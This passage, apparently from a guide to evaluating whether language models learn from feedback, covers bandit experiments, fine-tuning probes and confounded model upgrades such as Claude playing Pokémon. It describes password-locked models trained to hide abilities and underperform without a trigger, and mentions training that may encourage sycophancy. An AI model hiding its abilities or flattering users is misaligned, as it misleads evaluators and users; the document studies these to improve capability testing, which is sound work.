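Probabilities can also reveal an effect too small to change the answer. Suppose the model gives "lost card" a probability of 0.70 when "recorded" follows that answer in the record, and 0.55 when "wrong" follows it. The model chooses "lost card" both times, so its score stays the same, but the log odds of that answer fall from 0.85 to 0.20. If this happens consistently across many queries, the model is responding to the verdict.

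Finally, the evaluator should run the same test on a second model. A larger model from the same family is a good check on the test. If it also fails, the evaluator should look for a fault in the scoring or instructions before drawing conclusions about the small model. If it succeeds, the test can be passed, but the small model may still lack the ability or be overloaded. A small model from another family helps show whether the failure is typical of models that size, as the contrast between Qwen3 and OLMo-2 illustrates.

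### When a less demanding test misleads

Many companies don't reveal the probabilities behind their models' answers, which is why Hu and Frank tested only open models. An evaluator can estimate these probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, but reliably detecting a fall in an answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.55 would take about 160 answers to each version of the prompt. Estimates made this way also include the effect of any reasoning the model does before it answers.

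Guessing is a problem in any test with few options. On 20 two-way choices, a model that guesses will get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. More items make a lucky score less likely, but they don't stop a model from using clues in the options themselves. Pasternak checked for this by removing the context that determined which sentence was better. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some of the sentences must have looked better on their own. At the bank, the baseline without a record checks for the same problem.

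Some researchers doubt that choosing between two options is a good measure of ability. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) argues for judging models by the language they produce, as child-language researchers usually judge children. By one long-standing criterion, a child has acquired a form only after using it correctly in at least 90% of the places that require it. A model that gives the right form a slightly higher probability than the wrong one would fall well short of that standard.

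Such a small difference wouldn't help the bank, because a model that lowers its probability for "lost card" from 0.70 to 0.55 still files the query there. It could matter more for a dangerous skill. If feedback raises the chance of success on each attempt from 0.1% to 1%, the model will still fail almost every attempt. But over a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to 63%, which matters if an attacker can tell which attempt worked.

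## Changing the prompt, the history, the tools and the training

A model that fails even a less demanding test might succeed with more help. The evaluator at the bank can reword the prompt, reorganise the record of past attempts, give the model a tool, or train it. That order runs roughly from cheap to costly. A new prompt takes minutes to try, while training needs suitable data and either the model's weights or a company's fine-tuning service. What a success or failure implies also depends on the help:

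| Help added | If the model now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer prompt | It could already learn from the raw record | The old wording was not the only obstacle |
| A reorganised record | It can learn once other software has prepared the record | Finding and adding up entries was not the only difficulty |
| A tool, such as a program for running code | The model and the tool can do the task together | Calculation was not the only difficulty, or the model uses the tool badly |
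| Training | It had the ability, or the training taught it | The ability is more likely to be missing, if the same training works on models known to have it |

Experiments with a simple gambling problem show that a model may face several obstacles at once, so the evaluator should keep the earlier help while adding more.

### The multi-armed bandit

The problem takes its name from slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates and has a limited number of plays. Each play reveals only what one machine paid that time. The gambler has to exploit, by playing the machine that has paid best so far, and explore, by trying machines that may have looked bad only through bad luck.

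Bandit tasks remove most of the complications of the bank test. The model chooses among the same few options every round, with no queries to understand and no long list of categories. If it does badly, it has trouble with the feedback itself or with how the test presents it.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave this problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all models from 2023. In the main version, the model chose among five buttons. The best button gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four did so with probability 0.4.

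A program that presses every button once and then always picks the one with the best average often fails. If the best button gives no reward on its first press and any other button gives one, the program never returns to the best button. The chance of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%, and the program can also go wrong later. In 48% of 1,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds, it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds.

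Standard bandit algorithms avoid this trap. UCB ("upper confidence bound") adds a bonus of √(1/*n*) to the average reward of a button it has pressed *n* times, then presses the button with the highest total. A button pressed four times gets a bonus of 0.5, and one pressed a hundred times gets 0.1, so UCB keeps returning to the buttons it has pressed least. It ignored the best button in only 2% of runs.

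With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 behaved more like the first program. In over 60% of its twenty 500-round runs, it chose the best button only a few times and then never again. More rounds would probably not have helped, because a model that has stopped pressing a button gets no new evidence about it.

### Thirty-two prompt designs

Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five features of the prompt, each with two settings, which gives 32 designs. The prompt could:

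- describe the task as pressing buttons or as showing adverts
- hint at the need to balance exploring and exploiting, or leave this out
- give the history as a raw list, or as the number of presses and average payout for each button
- ask for one choice, or for a probability for each button
- allow written reasoning, or ask only for the answer.

GPT-4 was slow and expensive, so in the main experiment they tried it with only ten combinations of prompt design and randomness setting, for ten runs of 100 rounds each. Six of the ten show what the changes did separately and together:

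| Prompt for GPT-4 | Runs in which it ignored the best button throughout the second half |
|---|---|
| Basic | 5 of 10 |
| Basic, with the hint | 7 of 10 |
| Basic, with the summarised history | 6 of 10 |
| Basic, with written reasoning | 5 of 10 |
| All three changes | 3 of 10 |
| All three, with an extra reminder to reason | 0 of 10 |

There were too few runs for the difference between five failures and seven to mean much. But the last combination of changes came close to solving the problem, while no single change did.

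This complicates the repair tests described earlier. If correcting one suspected cause brings no improvement, it is not the only cause, but it may still be one of several. An evaluator who tried the hint, the summary and the reasoning separately might have dismissed all three. It is safer to supply all the help at once and, if the model succeeds, remove one piece at a time.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues did this for the summary, using 40 new runs of 200 rounds for each version. GPT-4 ignored the best button in 3% of runs with the summary (about one run) and 12% with the raw list (about five). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The median payout was higher with the raw list. The researchers also relied on the pattern of choices, which was closer to a standard algorithm's with the summary. Even so, the evidence that GPT-4 needed the summary is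 weaker than their conclusion suggests.

Some measures could also have been misleading. In two other combinations, GPT-4 gave a probability for each button and never stopped pressing the best one, but only because it kept pressing all five almost equally often. Over 100 rounds, the basic prompt had a higher median payout than the successful one, because some runs settled on the best button early by luck. The loss from ignoring the best button became clear only in the runs of 500 rounds.

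### Two readings of one success

Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had the ability to explore and that a carefully designed prompt elicited it. They also give a less favourable reading, in which GPT-4's success depended on a summary computed by other software, and there may be no known way to produce one for more complicated problems.

The two readings are compatible. GPT-4 could explore when it had the averages, but it had not been shown to do so reliably from a raw record. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also mention later work in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded on the same problem after other software processed the history differently. Both models failed when the researchers removed that processing.

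The bank test is one of the more complicated problems. Averaging the payouts of five buttons is simple arithmetic, but a comparable summary of the bank's record would require working out which queries are similar, and that is much of what the model is supposed to learn.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to decide which help is acceptable. Under its definition, a model has an ability if it shows that ability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the ability. In a test of translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

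This matches the earlier rule against help that does the learning for the model. The bandit summary is a borderline case because it does the arithmetic for the model but leaves the model to decide when a button is worth trying again.

### The best of twenty prompts

Trying many prompts makes it more likely that the evaluator will find one that works, but also that one will appear to work by luck. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 prompts, the model truly succeeds 30% of the time with each, and each prompt gets 10 trials. The chance that a particular prompt scores 6 or more is 4.7%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

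1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁰ ≈ 62%

The evaluator will therefore probably find a prompt that seems to double the success rate, although all 20 are equally good.

The remedy is to test the winning prompt on fresh items. A prompt with a true success rate of 30% would score 60% or more on 50 fresh trials only about once in 100,000 attempts. For the bank, each trial of learning is a whole run, so the evaluator needs new runs with new queries and preferably new arbitrary labels.

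Krishnamurthy and colleagues had good reason to repeat their one success, because it could have been due to chance. If GPT-4 had ignored the best button in 30% of runs under all ten combinations, at least one combination would still have produced ten runs without a failure about a quarter of the time. The 40 new runs make chance a very unlikely explanation, because they included only one failure, and a true rate of 30% would have given about twelve.

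### Names, instructions and signs

Newer models can also be sensitive to how a bandit task is worded. Austin and colleagues scored models on a three-option task by the fraction of the largest possible loss they incurred, from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. In one version, the model recommended clothes and each option's reward stayed the same throughout. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 0.00 when the best option was named "Highest" and 1.00 when the worst option had that name. It scored 0.47 when the names were random strings.

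Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much steadier and matched UCB's score of 0.15 in most versions. But when the clothing options had descriptive names, its score was 0.07 if the names pointed to the best option and 0.56 if they pointed to the worst. An evaluator who tested it only with random strings would have missed this.

The researchers then warned the models that the names might mislead them. In another version, they also told the models to "make sure to explore". The models tried more options, especially with the second instruction. This usually reduced their losses when the names were misleading and increased them when the names were helpful. The effect varied widely between models and tasks, and there were only ten runs per condition.

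If a model does better after being told to explore, that is weak evidence of better judgement, because the model no longer has to decide whether exploring is worthwhile. To test whether a model can make that decision, the evaluator should give the goal and the number of rounds in the prompt without saying whether to explore.

Models also generally explored more when the average payouts were negative (−25, −50 and −75) than when they were positive (75, 50 and 25), although the gaps between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that a model's response to a reward depends on how the reward compares with the scale typical of its training data. The evaluator at the bank could easily try recording a rejection as −1 instead of 0.

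### Testing choosing and exploring separately

A low score on a bandit task doesn't show which part of the task was too hard. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) therefore tested the parts separately. A later revision added models from the GPT-5 family.

In the test of choosing, the model saw what all five buttons had paid in every past round, so it didn't need to explore. It had to name the button with the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the history grew longer and as the two highest averages got closer together.

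This partly explains the earlier failures. If GPT-4 could not tell from a raw list which button had given the best rewards, it would have struggled to exploit even if it had explored well, and a summary would remove that difficulty. GPT-5-mini's perfect score shows that it could identify the best button from a raw list, but not that it would explore when it had to gather the evidence itself.

In their exploration test, the model had to suggest a few promising options from a very large set, and a standard algorithm then tried them out. In one task, the options were films and the payouts came from a particular user's ratings. Ten films suggested by Mistral-7B earned about 735 points over 1,000 rounds, compared with 570 for ten random films. The model could draw on what it already knew about films, and it saw no payouts before making its suggestions. The result therefore doesn't show that a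 model can tell from feedback when to try something new, which is the skill GPT-4 lacked in the original bandit.

Tests of separate skills can also miss a failure that appears only in a full run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 histories of 30 rounds and asked only for the next choice. With two of the prompts that had failed in full runs, its choices fell within the range of the standard algorithms. The results depended heavily on where the histories came from. UCB, one of the standard algorithms, picked the least-tried button 46% of the time after a history of random choices, but only 9% of the time after a history it had produced itself.

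The evaluator at the bank should therefore take histories from the model's own runs. One test would use records with an accepted answer to a very similar query, to see whether the model reuses that answer. Another would use records with only rejected answers, to see whether the model tries a different category. If the model passes both tests and the reading test described earlier, but still fails the full run, the evaluator should look at the length of the record or at how the model combines these skills.

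### What a code interpreter adds

In a harder version of the choosing task, the best button depended on two numbers shown on a screen. The model saw past numbers and payouts, then chose a button for a new pair of numbers. This is a contextual bandit problem. The bank test is also one, because the right category depends on the query.

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4 on this task when neither had a tool. With a code interpreter, which let it write and run Python programs, GPT-4 overtook GPT-5.2. One experiment with the interpreter cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and less than five minutes without it.

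The comparison shows that GPT-4's score without an interpreter understated what it could do with one. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than GPT-5.2 at learning from the history, because Harris and Slivkins did not give GPT-5.2 an interpreter. Stronger models have since replaced both.

The interpreter did not help in another task, where the model read a description of a room and chose an action, such as eating some food or leaving. The payouts were still numbers but followed a more complicated rule. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, chose the best action 70% of the time. Every model did worse, and GPT-4o with the interpreter came last of all the versions tested.

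Harris and Slivkins suggest that a model has to choose a method for such a problem and then carry it out correctly. An interpreter helps most with the second step, and precise calculation won't correct the answer if the model picks an unsuitable method. The evaluator should read the programs the model writes, because a model may fail with the tool by using it poorly.

They also shortened long histories by keeping only the rounds most similar to the current one, averaging groups of similar rounds, or both. With two buttons and 4,000 past rounds, too many for GPT-4's context window, this let GPT-4 choose correctly about 80% to 90% of the time. Asking it to reason in writing, which usually improves performance, lowered this to between 60% and 85%. With five buttons and five numbers on the screen, the best of these methods brought GPT-4o to only about 60%, well below linear regression.

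### Training as a probe

If prompts, summaries and tools have all failed, fine-tuning is the strongest remaining test. But before evaluators conclude anything if fine-tuning fails too, they need to know whether it can recover an ability the model definitely has.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried different methods of restoring the good answers without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of its ability each method recovered.

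Fine-tuning on good answers worked best. For programming and mathematics, a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on good answers from one part of a subject also tended to restore performance in the rest. Answers written by a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, no matter how many the researchers used.

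When they had no good answers to copy, they used reinforcement learning, which lets a model try many answers and trains it on the successful ones. This recovered most of the programming ability. It worked much less well for mathematics when the model's starting answers were so poor that it rarely found a correct one to learn from. Monea and colleagues' models had the same difficulty with arbitrary labels. If reinforcement learning fails, that is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than if fine-tuning on good answers fails.

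Recovering a hidden ability may be harder in ordinary models than these results suggest, because the researchers created the obstacle through training and it may have been unusually easy to remove. In a small artificial task, models trained from the start to hide the ability needed two to four times as much data to recover it as models trained to hide it later.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

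Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models already had the ability. When this isn't known, a model that succeeds after fine-tuning may have had the ability all along or may have learned it during the training.

A gain from fine-tuning on examples or from reinforcement learning does not establish whether the ability is new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) rejects the assumption that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities and reinforcement learning creates new ones. The examples used in fine-tuning may come from a stronger model and contain solutions that the trained model could never have found. Reinforcement learning may only increase the frequency of answers that the model already gave occasionally.

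For the bank, the training records should come from other subjects, for the same reason as the worked examples discussed earlier. Each record should contain verdicts on earlier answers and use new arbitrary labels. If the model then learns faster from verdicts on bank queries with labels it has never seen, the training has either improved its use of feedback or revealed an ability it already had.

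Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose telling revealing from teaching by how much information the model has to absorb. A model that already has an ability should need only enough to identify which of its abilities to use. They measure this as

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

EDL stands for "excess description length". Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the *i*th training example just before it trains on that example, and *L* is the fully trained model's average loss on new examples. If the model assigns probability *p* to the right answer, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits, which is larger when *p* is smaller.

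As an invented example, suppose two models start by guessing among 77 categories, with a loss of about 6.3 bits per answer, and both end at 0.5 bits. The first model's loss falls to 3 bits on the second example, 1 bit on the third and 0.5 bits from then on, so its EDL is 5.8 + 2.5 + 0.5, or 8.8 bits. The second model improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 2,900 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the second absorbed more than 300 times as much information and is much more likely to have learned something new.

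*Bits That Count* reports that a single example can sometimes be enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance, while teaching a new ability takes orders of magnitude more information. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues also found that models needed about 10 to 100 times less information to learn a task if they had first learned a skill it required, such as multiplication.

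A model may spend the first part of its training learning the format of the answer, so Donoway and colleagues recommend calculating the loss only on the answer itself, without the surrounding words. They also shuffled the labels as a control, and EDL fell almost to zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn that would help with new examples.

EDL depends on the training method, so an evaluator can compare models only if they are all trained the same way. Donoway and colleagues developed it for fine-tuning on examples and say applying it to reinforcement learning needs further work. EDL is also a matter of degree, and a model that needs a moderate amount of information may already have had part of the ability.

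### Training on a teacher's comments

It can be hard to tell whether training reveals an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one, as with the training that Klissarov and colleagues used. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models made only limited use of a teacher model's comments. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved an equation incorrectly, received a specific correction, and repeated the same solution. After another correction, it gave that solution again without any reasoning.

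The researchers used reinforcement learning on conversations between the student and the teacher. The student received a reward only if it reached the correct answer before the conversation ran out of turns. All the problems were mathematical. They then compared the trained Flash with the original and with a version that had trained on mathematics problems without a teacher, with one attempt at each. These are some of the scores on tasks outside mathematics:

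| Task | Original | Trained on single attempts | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic puzzles, with a teacher | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Competitive programming, with a teacher | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Visual puzzles, with a teacher | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Finding groups of related words, no teacher | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Finding a way through a maze, no teacher | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
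| Decoding circuits, no teacher | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Editing code, no teacher | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Word chaining, no teacher | 36.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 |

Training on conversations improved performance on all three tasks with a teacher, while training on single attempts made almost no difference, so extra practice at mathematics doesn't explain the gains. Across ten tasks without a teacher, the model trained on conversations beat the original on eight, though some of the gains were tiny, and did worse at editing code and chaining words. An evaluator who uses training to test what a model can do should check for such losses, because the trained model may no longer represent the original on other tasks.

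The clearest evidence about feedback comes from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. Three kinds of training improved its first attempts at mathematics problems by similar amounts. The version trained on conversations then increased its lead over the others with each round of feedback, so its advantage came from what it did after receiving feedback.

These gains don't show whether Flash or Gemma already had the ability. The gains spread to unrelated tasks, which could be because training taught the models a general skill or because it made them more likely to revise answers they could already have improved.

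Klissarov and colleagues also raise the possibility that this kind of training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The evaluator can test for this by giving the trained model false comments on correct answers. A model that has learned to weigh feedback should often keep those answers, at least when it can verify them, while one that has only become more likely to change its answers will abandon them. This test suits mathematics better than the bank's arbitrary labels, which the model can verify only through the feedback.

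## Working out what improved when a newer model succeeds

Suppose the bank replaces its model with a newer one from the same company, and this time the learning curve rises. Something similar happened with Epoch AI's board game, where only the newer models improved with practice. Better in-context learning could explain the rise, but so could other changes, since a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways. This is a confounded upgrade, a change of model in which several things improve at once, so the evaluator cannot credit the gain to any one of them.

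Some of the differences lie in how the company made the model, such as its size, its training data and its post-training (everything after the initial training). Others appear only when the model runs. Any of these could help in the bank test even if the model is no better at working out what a verdict implies:

| What changed | How it could raise the learning curve |
|---|---|
| Context window | The prompt keeps old entries that the software used to drop |
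| Reasoning length | The model has more computation for comparing a new query with old ones |
| Hallucination rate | The model misreports fewer verdicts |
| Perception | If the record arrives as screenshots, the model misreads fewer of them |
| Scaffold | Other software tidies the record or reminds the model to consult it |
| Practice in training | The model has sorted similar queries before and needs fewer corrections |

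A larger model may misreport fewer verdicts because it is larger, so its size and its lower hallucination rate can both explain its success. An evaluator needs to test each skill separately to find out which one improved. Finding out which change in training produced the improvement requires a developer to compare models that differ only in that change.

### Claude and Pokémon Red

The best-documented example is the video game Pokémon Red, in which the player explores towns and caves, wins eight badges by beating gym leaders, and crosses a cave called Victory Road to reach the final battles. The game gives constant feedback, for instance when a wall stops the character. But a playthrough is far too long to fit in a context window, so a model has to rely on notes.

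Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges, while Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. Anthropic credited the combination of extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, and training on agent tasks. Earlier Sonnet models had no extended thinking, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Users could switch extended thinking off in 3.7, and a run without it would have shown how much of the gain depended on it.

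The public version of the test, which Anthropic's David Hershey streamed online, also included help with interpreting the screen. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey added an overlay and a way to read the game's memory because the model often misinterpreted what was shown.

False notes were another obstacle. Viewers reported that in one early run, Claude 3.7's notes were almost entirely wrong about how far it had got and what to do next, and it kept searching the southern wall of one city for a way forward. A later model that wrote accurate notes could get past that point even if it were no better at learning from what it saw.

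Note-keeping seems to have improved. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models after 14,000 steps of playing Pokémon, where a step is one round of reasoning and action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Claude Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including one of lessons from its own failures, and had earned three badges. However, a model that gets further has more worth writing down, so the better notes may be partly a result of its progress.

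Claude Opus 4.5 won all eight badges, then got stuck in Victory Road and was still there at 230,000 steps when *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* appeared. The post attributes much of the model's progress to persistence, because viewers repeatedly gave up on the run before Claude stumbled on a solution. The scaffold had also changed. Joshua Levine quotes the developer's list of changes, one of which stopped the navigation tool from crossing floor tiles that spin the character around. This made it easier to get through a maze where earlier models had been stuck for months.

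### The run that finished the game

Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May 2026. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, written by observers who had followed the runs, attributes this to accumulated small improvements. Opus 4.5 had spent about 50,000 steps in one office building and 112,000 in a mansion. Opus 4.6 needed only about 30,000 steps to reach Victory Road, but then spent months failing to push boulders onto floor switches.

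Opus 4.6 needed far fewer steps than Opus 4.5 to reach Victory Road. Comparing the models only by whether they finished the game makes Opus 4.6 look no better than Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 look like a breakthrough. A player has to pass every obstacle to finish, so the model that passes the last one can easily get credit for improvements made in earlier models.

Several things changed with Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* announced support for higher-resolution images and a new setting for longer reasoning. Hershey gave the model tools to zoom in on the screen and store screenshots, and let it press more buttons in one step. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to throw away the item that teaches Dig. Earlier models had used that move to leave caves when they were stuck, which undid their progress.

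The post credits better vision, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without the zoom tool. But one viewer replied that Opus 4.6 had seen them too and often dismissed them as items or decoration. It had once written down what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its files. By this account, Opus 4.6's main obstacles were reasoning and memory.

Two short tests could help settle this. The evaluator could show Opus 4.6 a screenshot outside the game and ask it to describe the tile, to check whether it can see the tile. In a repair test, the evaluator would tell the model during the game that the tile is a switch, to check whether failing to recognise the switch had held it back.

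The observers also thought Opus 4.7 was less likely to think it saw an object just because it was looking for one. They judged this by watching and did not count errors, and they note that it may be part of the model's better vision.

Readers asked whether older models would do better with the new scaffold, and were told that nobody knows for certain because the game is too long and expensive for rigorous comparisons. Step counts are also hard to compare, since Opus 4.7 could do more in each step. One reader suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

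### Playing from screenshots alone

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from June 2026, provides a stronger comparison. It reports that Claude Fable 5 beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools.

Fable 5 had fewer tools, so extra tools can't explain its success. Removing them might even have helped a little, because a scaffold built for an older model can hinder a newer one. Anthropic found, for example, that the memory resets it had added to stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing tasks early were no longer useful with Opus 4.5. But the result doesn't show whether Fable 5 was better at seeing, planning, keeping notes or recalling the game from its training.

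Anthropic published no code, step count or number of attempts, so Qingze Hu built a similar scaffold and ran Fable 5 on a Chinese translation of FireRed (*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*). The model saw one screenshot at a time, along with its recent history and its own notes. It won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, and the run cost $65.40. This supports Anthropic's claim for the opening of the game, though it was only one run.

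Some of what Fable 5 knew about the game did not come from the screen. It wrote "Oak's Parcel" in its notes 141 turns before the game first mentioned that item, although Hu had instructed it not to rely on its knowledge of Pokémon. When Hu tried the same set-up on Pokémon Crystal, the model failed to cross an early route in 763 turns, with three starts from the beginning. Hu concludes that Fable 5 did better on FireRed because it remembered that game in more detail. The contrast fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the games also differ in their maps and graphics, and Hu did not separately measure the model's knowledge of either game.

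If Fable 5 learned more about FireRed in training than its predecessors did, some of its advantage comes from that knowledge and not from better learning during play. Hu proposes testing models on altered maps, where a route remembered from training would be wrong.

Hu's experiments also changed the prompt slightly along with the model. In an earlier run, a small model wrote in its notes that "All movement directions fail" and trusted this for more than 1,800 turns. Hu then added an instruction to treat notes as guesses and test them again. Fable 5 had this instruction and the small model did not, so if Fable 5 was less misled by its notes, the prompt may be part of the reason.

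### When newer models have had more practice

The same problem affects ordinary tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies models whose training prepared them for the kind of question in a test. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choose the data by checking which mixture raises scores on well-known tests. This isn't cheating, because the models need not have seen the test itself.

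The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted the equation

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the compute used in initial training, and *r* is the score from guessing. Once log *C* passes *c*ₑ, accuracy starts to rise at a rate set by α. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' lead at equal compute. ε is random variation.

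They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, and fitted the equation again. As a check, they also gave the practice to some copies of the older models and compared them with copies that had none. The leads, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
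| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared after all the models received the same amount of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning alone gave older models a lead of about the same size. Models with more compute still did better afterwards, so the fine-tuning had not simply brought every model to the same score.

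Another experiment suggests that newer models benefit from practice with the multiple-choice format. They had no significant lead on two other tests, which scored models by the probability they gave to each answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU.

The newer models' higher scores are still real. Someone who needs multiple-choice questions answered and won't fine-tune a model first is better off with a newer one. The results concern the source of that advantage, and the models tested are now several generations old.

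An evaluator with access to the weights could adapt the method to the bank test by fine-tuning both models on feedback records from other subjects. If the gap closes, the newer model's advantage probably came from similar practice. The newer model might still be better at learning from feedback, because practice can teach a skill, but an advantage gained this way is less likely to extend to feedback in an unfamiliar form.

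### Emergent abilities and in-context learning

Conversely, better in-context learning in a newer model can look like some other new ability. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) examined "emergent" abilities, which larger models have, smaller models lack, and the smaller models' scores don't predict. They suspected that many of these abilities depended on examples in the prompt or on instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

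The study tested 20 models on 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier research had called emergent. It tested each model on each task both with five worked examples in the prompt and with none, and it included many of the models in versions with and without instruction tuning. The crucial condition was a GPT model with no instruction tuning and no worked examples.

In that condition, only two tasks still showed a clear emergent ability, even in a model with 175 billion weights. One tested the grammar of nonsense words and the other tested facts about Hinduism, and Lu and colleagues judged that neither required reasoning. They reproduced the earlier findings when they used both aids. They argue that instruction tuning lets a model treat an instruction somewhat like a set of examples, and that both aids therefore rely on in-context learning.

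Lu and colleagues may have measured an elicitation failure rather than a missing ability, because a model without examples or instruction tuning may not know what the tester wants. In Lampinen's grammar experiment, a few examples seemed to reveal knowledge the models already had. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such a failure by rewording the prompts for untuned models and reading samples of the answers, which reduces the problem but can't rule it out.

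Lu and colleagues' claim that the absence of emergent reasoning abilities helps to show that models are safe is also open to dispute. Someone who wants to misuse a model can put five examples in the prompt, so an ability that needs examples is still available. Lu and colleagues answer that in-context learning is predictable, because smaller models already show some of it. But an evaluator can know that models will get better at using examples without knowing which dangerous tasks the examples will make possible.

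Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a different method and found that smaller models begin to succeed at a task with more training on it, so the ability's apparent emergence gradually fades. Both studies suggest that the size at which an ability appears depends on how much help the models have had.

### Crossing models with conditions

The best remedy for a confounded upgrade is to test both models under both the old and the new conditions. Suppose, in an invented example, that the evaluator at the bank suspects hallucination. In one condition the models get the raw history, including whatever they have written about it. In the other, software corrects any statement that contradicts the record but adds no advice. Accuracy on held-out queries at the end of the runs is:

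| | Raw history | Checked history | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| New model | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Gain from the upgrade | 50 points | 20 points | |

If the bank upgrades the model and checks the history, accuracy rises from 20% to 75%. The upgrade's share of that 55-point gain depends on which change comes first. If the bank upgrades first, the new model adds 50 points and checking the history adds 5. If it checks the history first, checking adds 35 points and the new model adds 20.

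Neither order is more correct. The upgrade adds 50 points in one order and 20 in the other. This 30-point difference is an interaction, which arises because the upgrade and the checking produce some of the same gains. Averaging over the two orders would credit the upgrade with 35 points and checking with 20, but it would hide the overlap, so the evaluator should report all four scores.

The table narrows down what improved. Fewer false statements about the record can't explain the 20 points that remain with a checked history, because the software has corrected those statements for both models. The overlap suggests that the new model makes fewer such statements or copes with them better. The evaluator should also measure each model's ceiling with correct worked examples. If the new model's ceiling is 76%, checking could not have added much, whatever the cause.

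An evaluator who ran only the old model with raw history and the new model with checked history would see the 55-point rise but couldn't tell how much came from the model and how much from the checked history. The Pokémon comparisons have this problem whenever the model and the scaffold changed together. So do the bandit experiments in which GPT-4 overtook GPT-5.2 but only GPT-4 had a code interpreter.

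The design needs repeated runs. If final accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points across runs, ten runs of each combination would give the interaction a standard error of about six points. An interaction of 30 points would be clear, but one of 10 could easily be chance. The number of runs also grows quickly as factors are added, since eight factors with two settings each have 256 combinations.

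Anthropic comes close to publishing such a comparison for Slay the Spire, a card game. Access to a folder of notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Here the interaction is reversed, since the newer model gained more from the help. But Anthropic's announcement gives only the ratio, not the four scores, so readers can't calculate how much the upgrade improved performance with or without notes.

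### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games designed to be unfamiliar, so that a model can't rely on remembered walkthroughs. The model sees coloured grids and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Its score on a level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the model took, squared (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If the human needed 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores 1%. Taking half as many actions quadruples the score, so a modest gain in efficiency can look like a large gain in ability.

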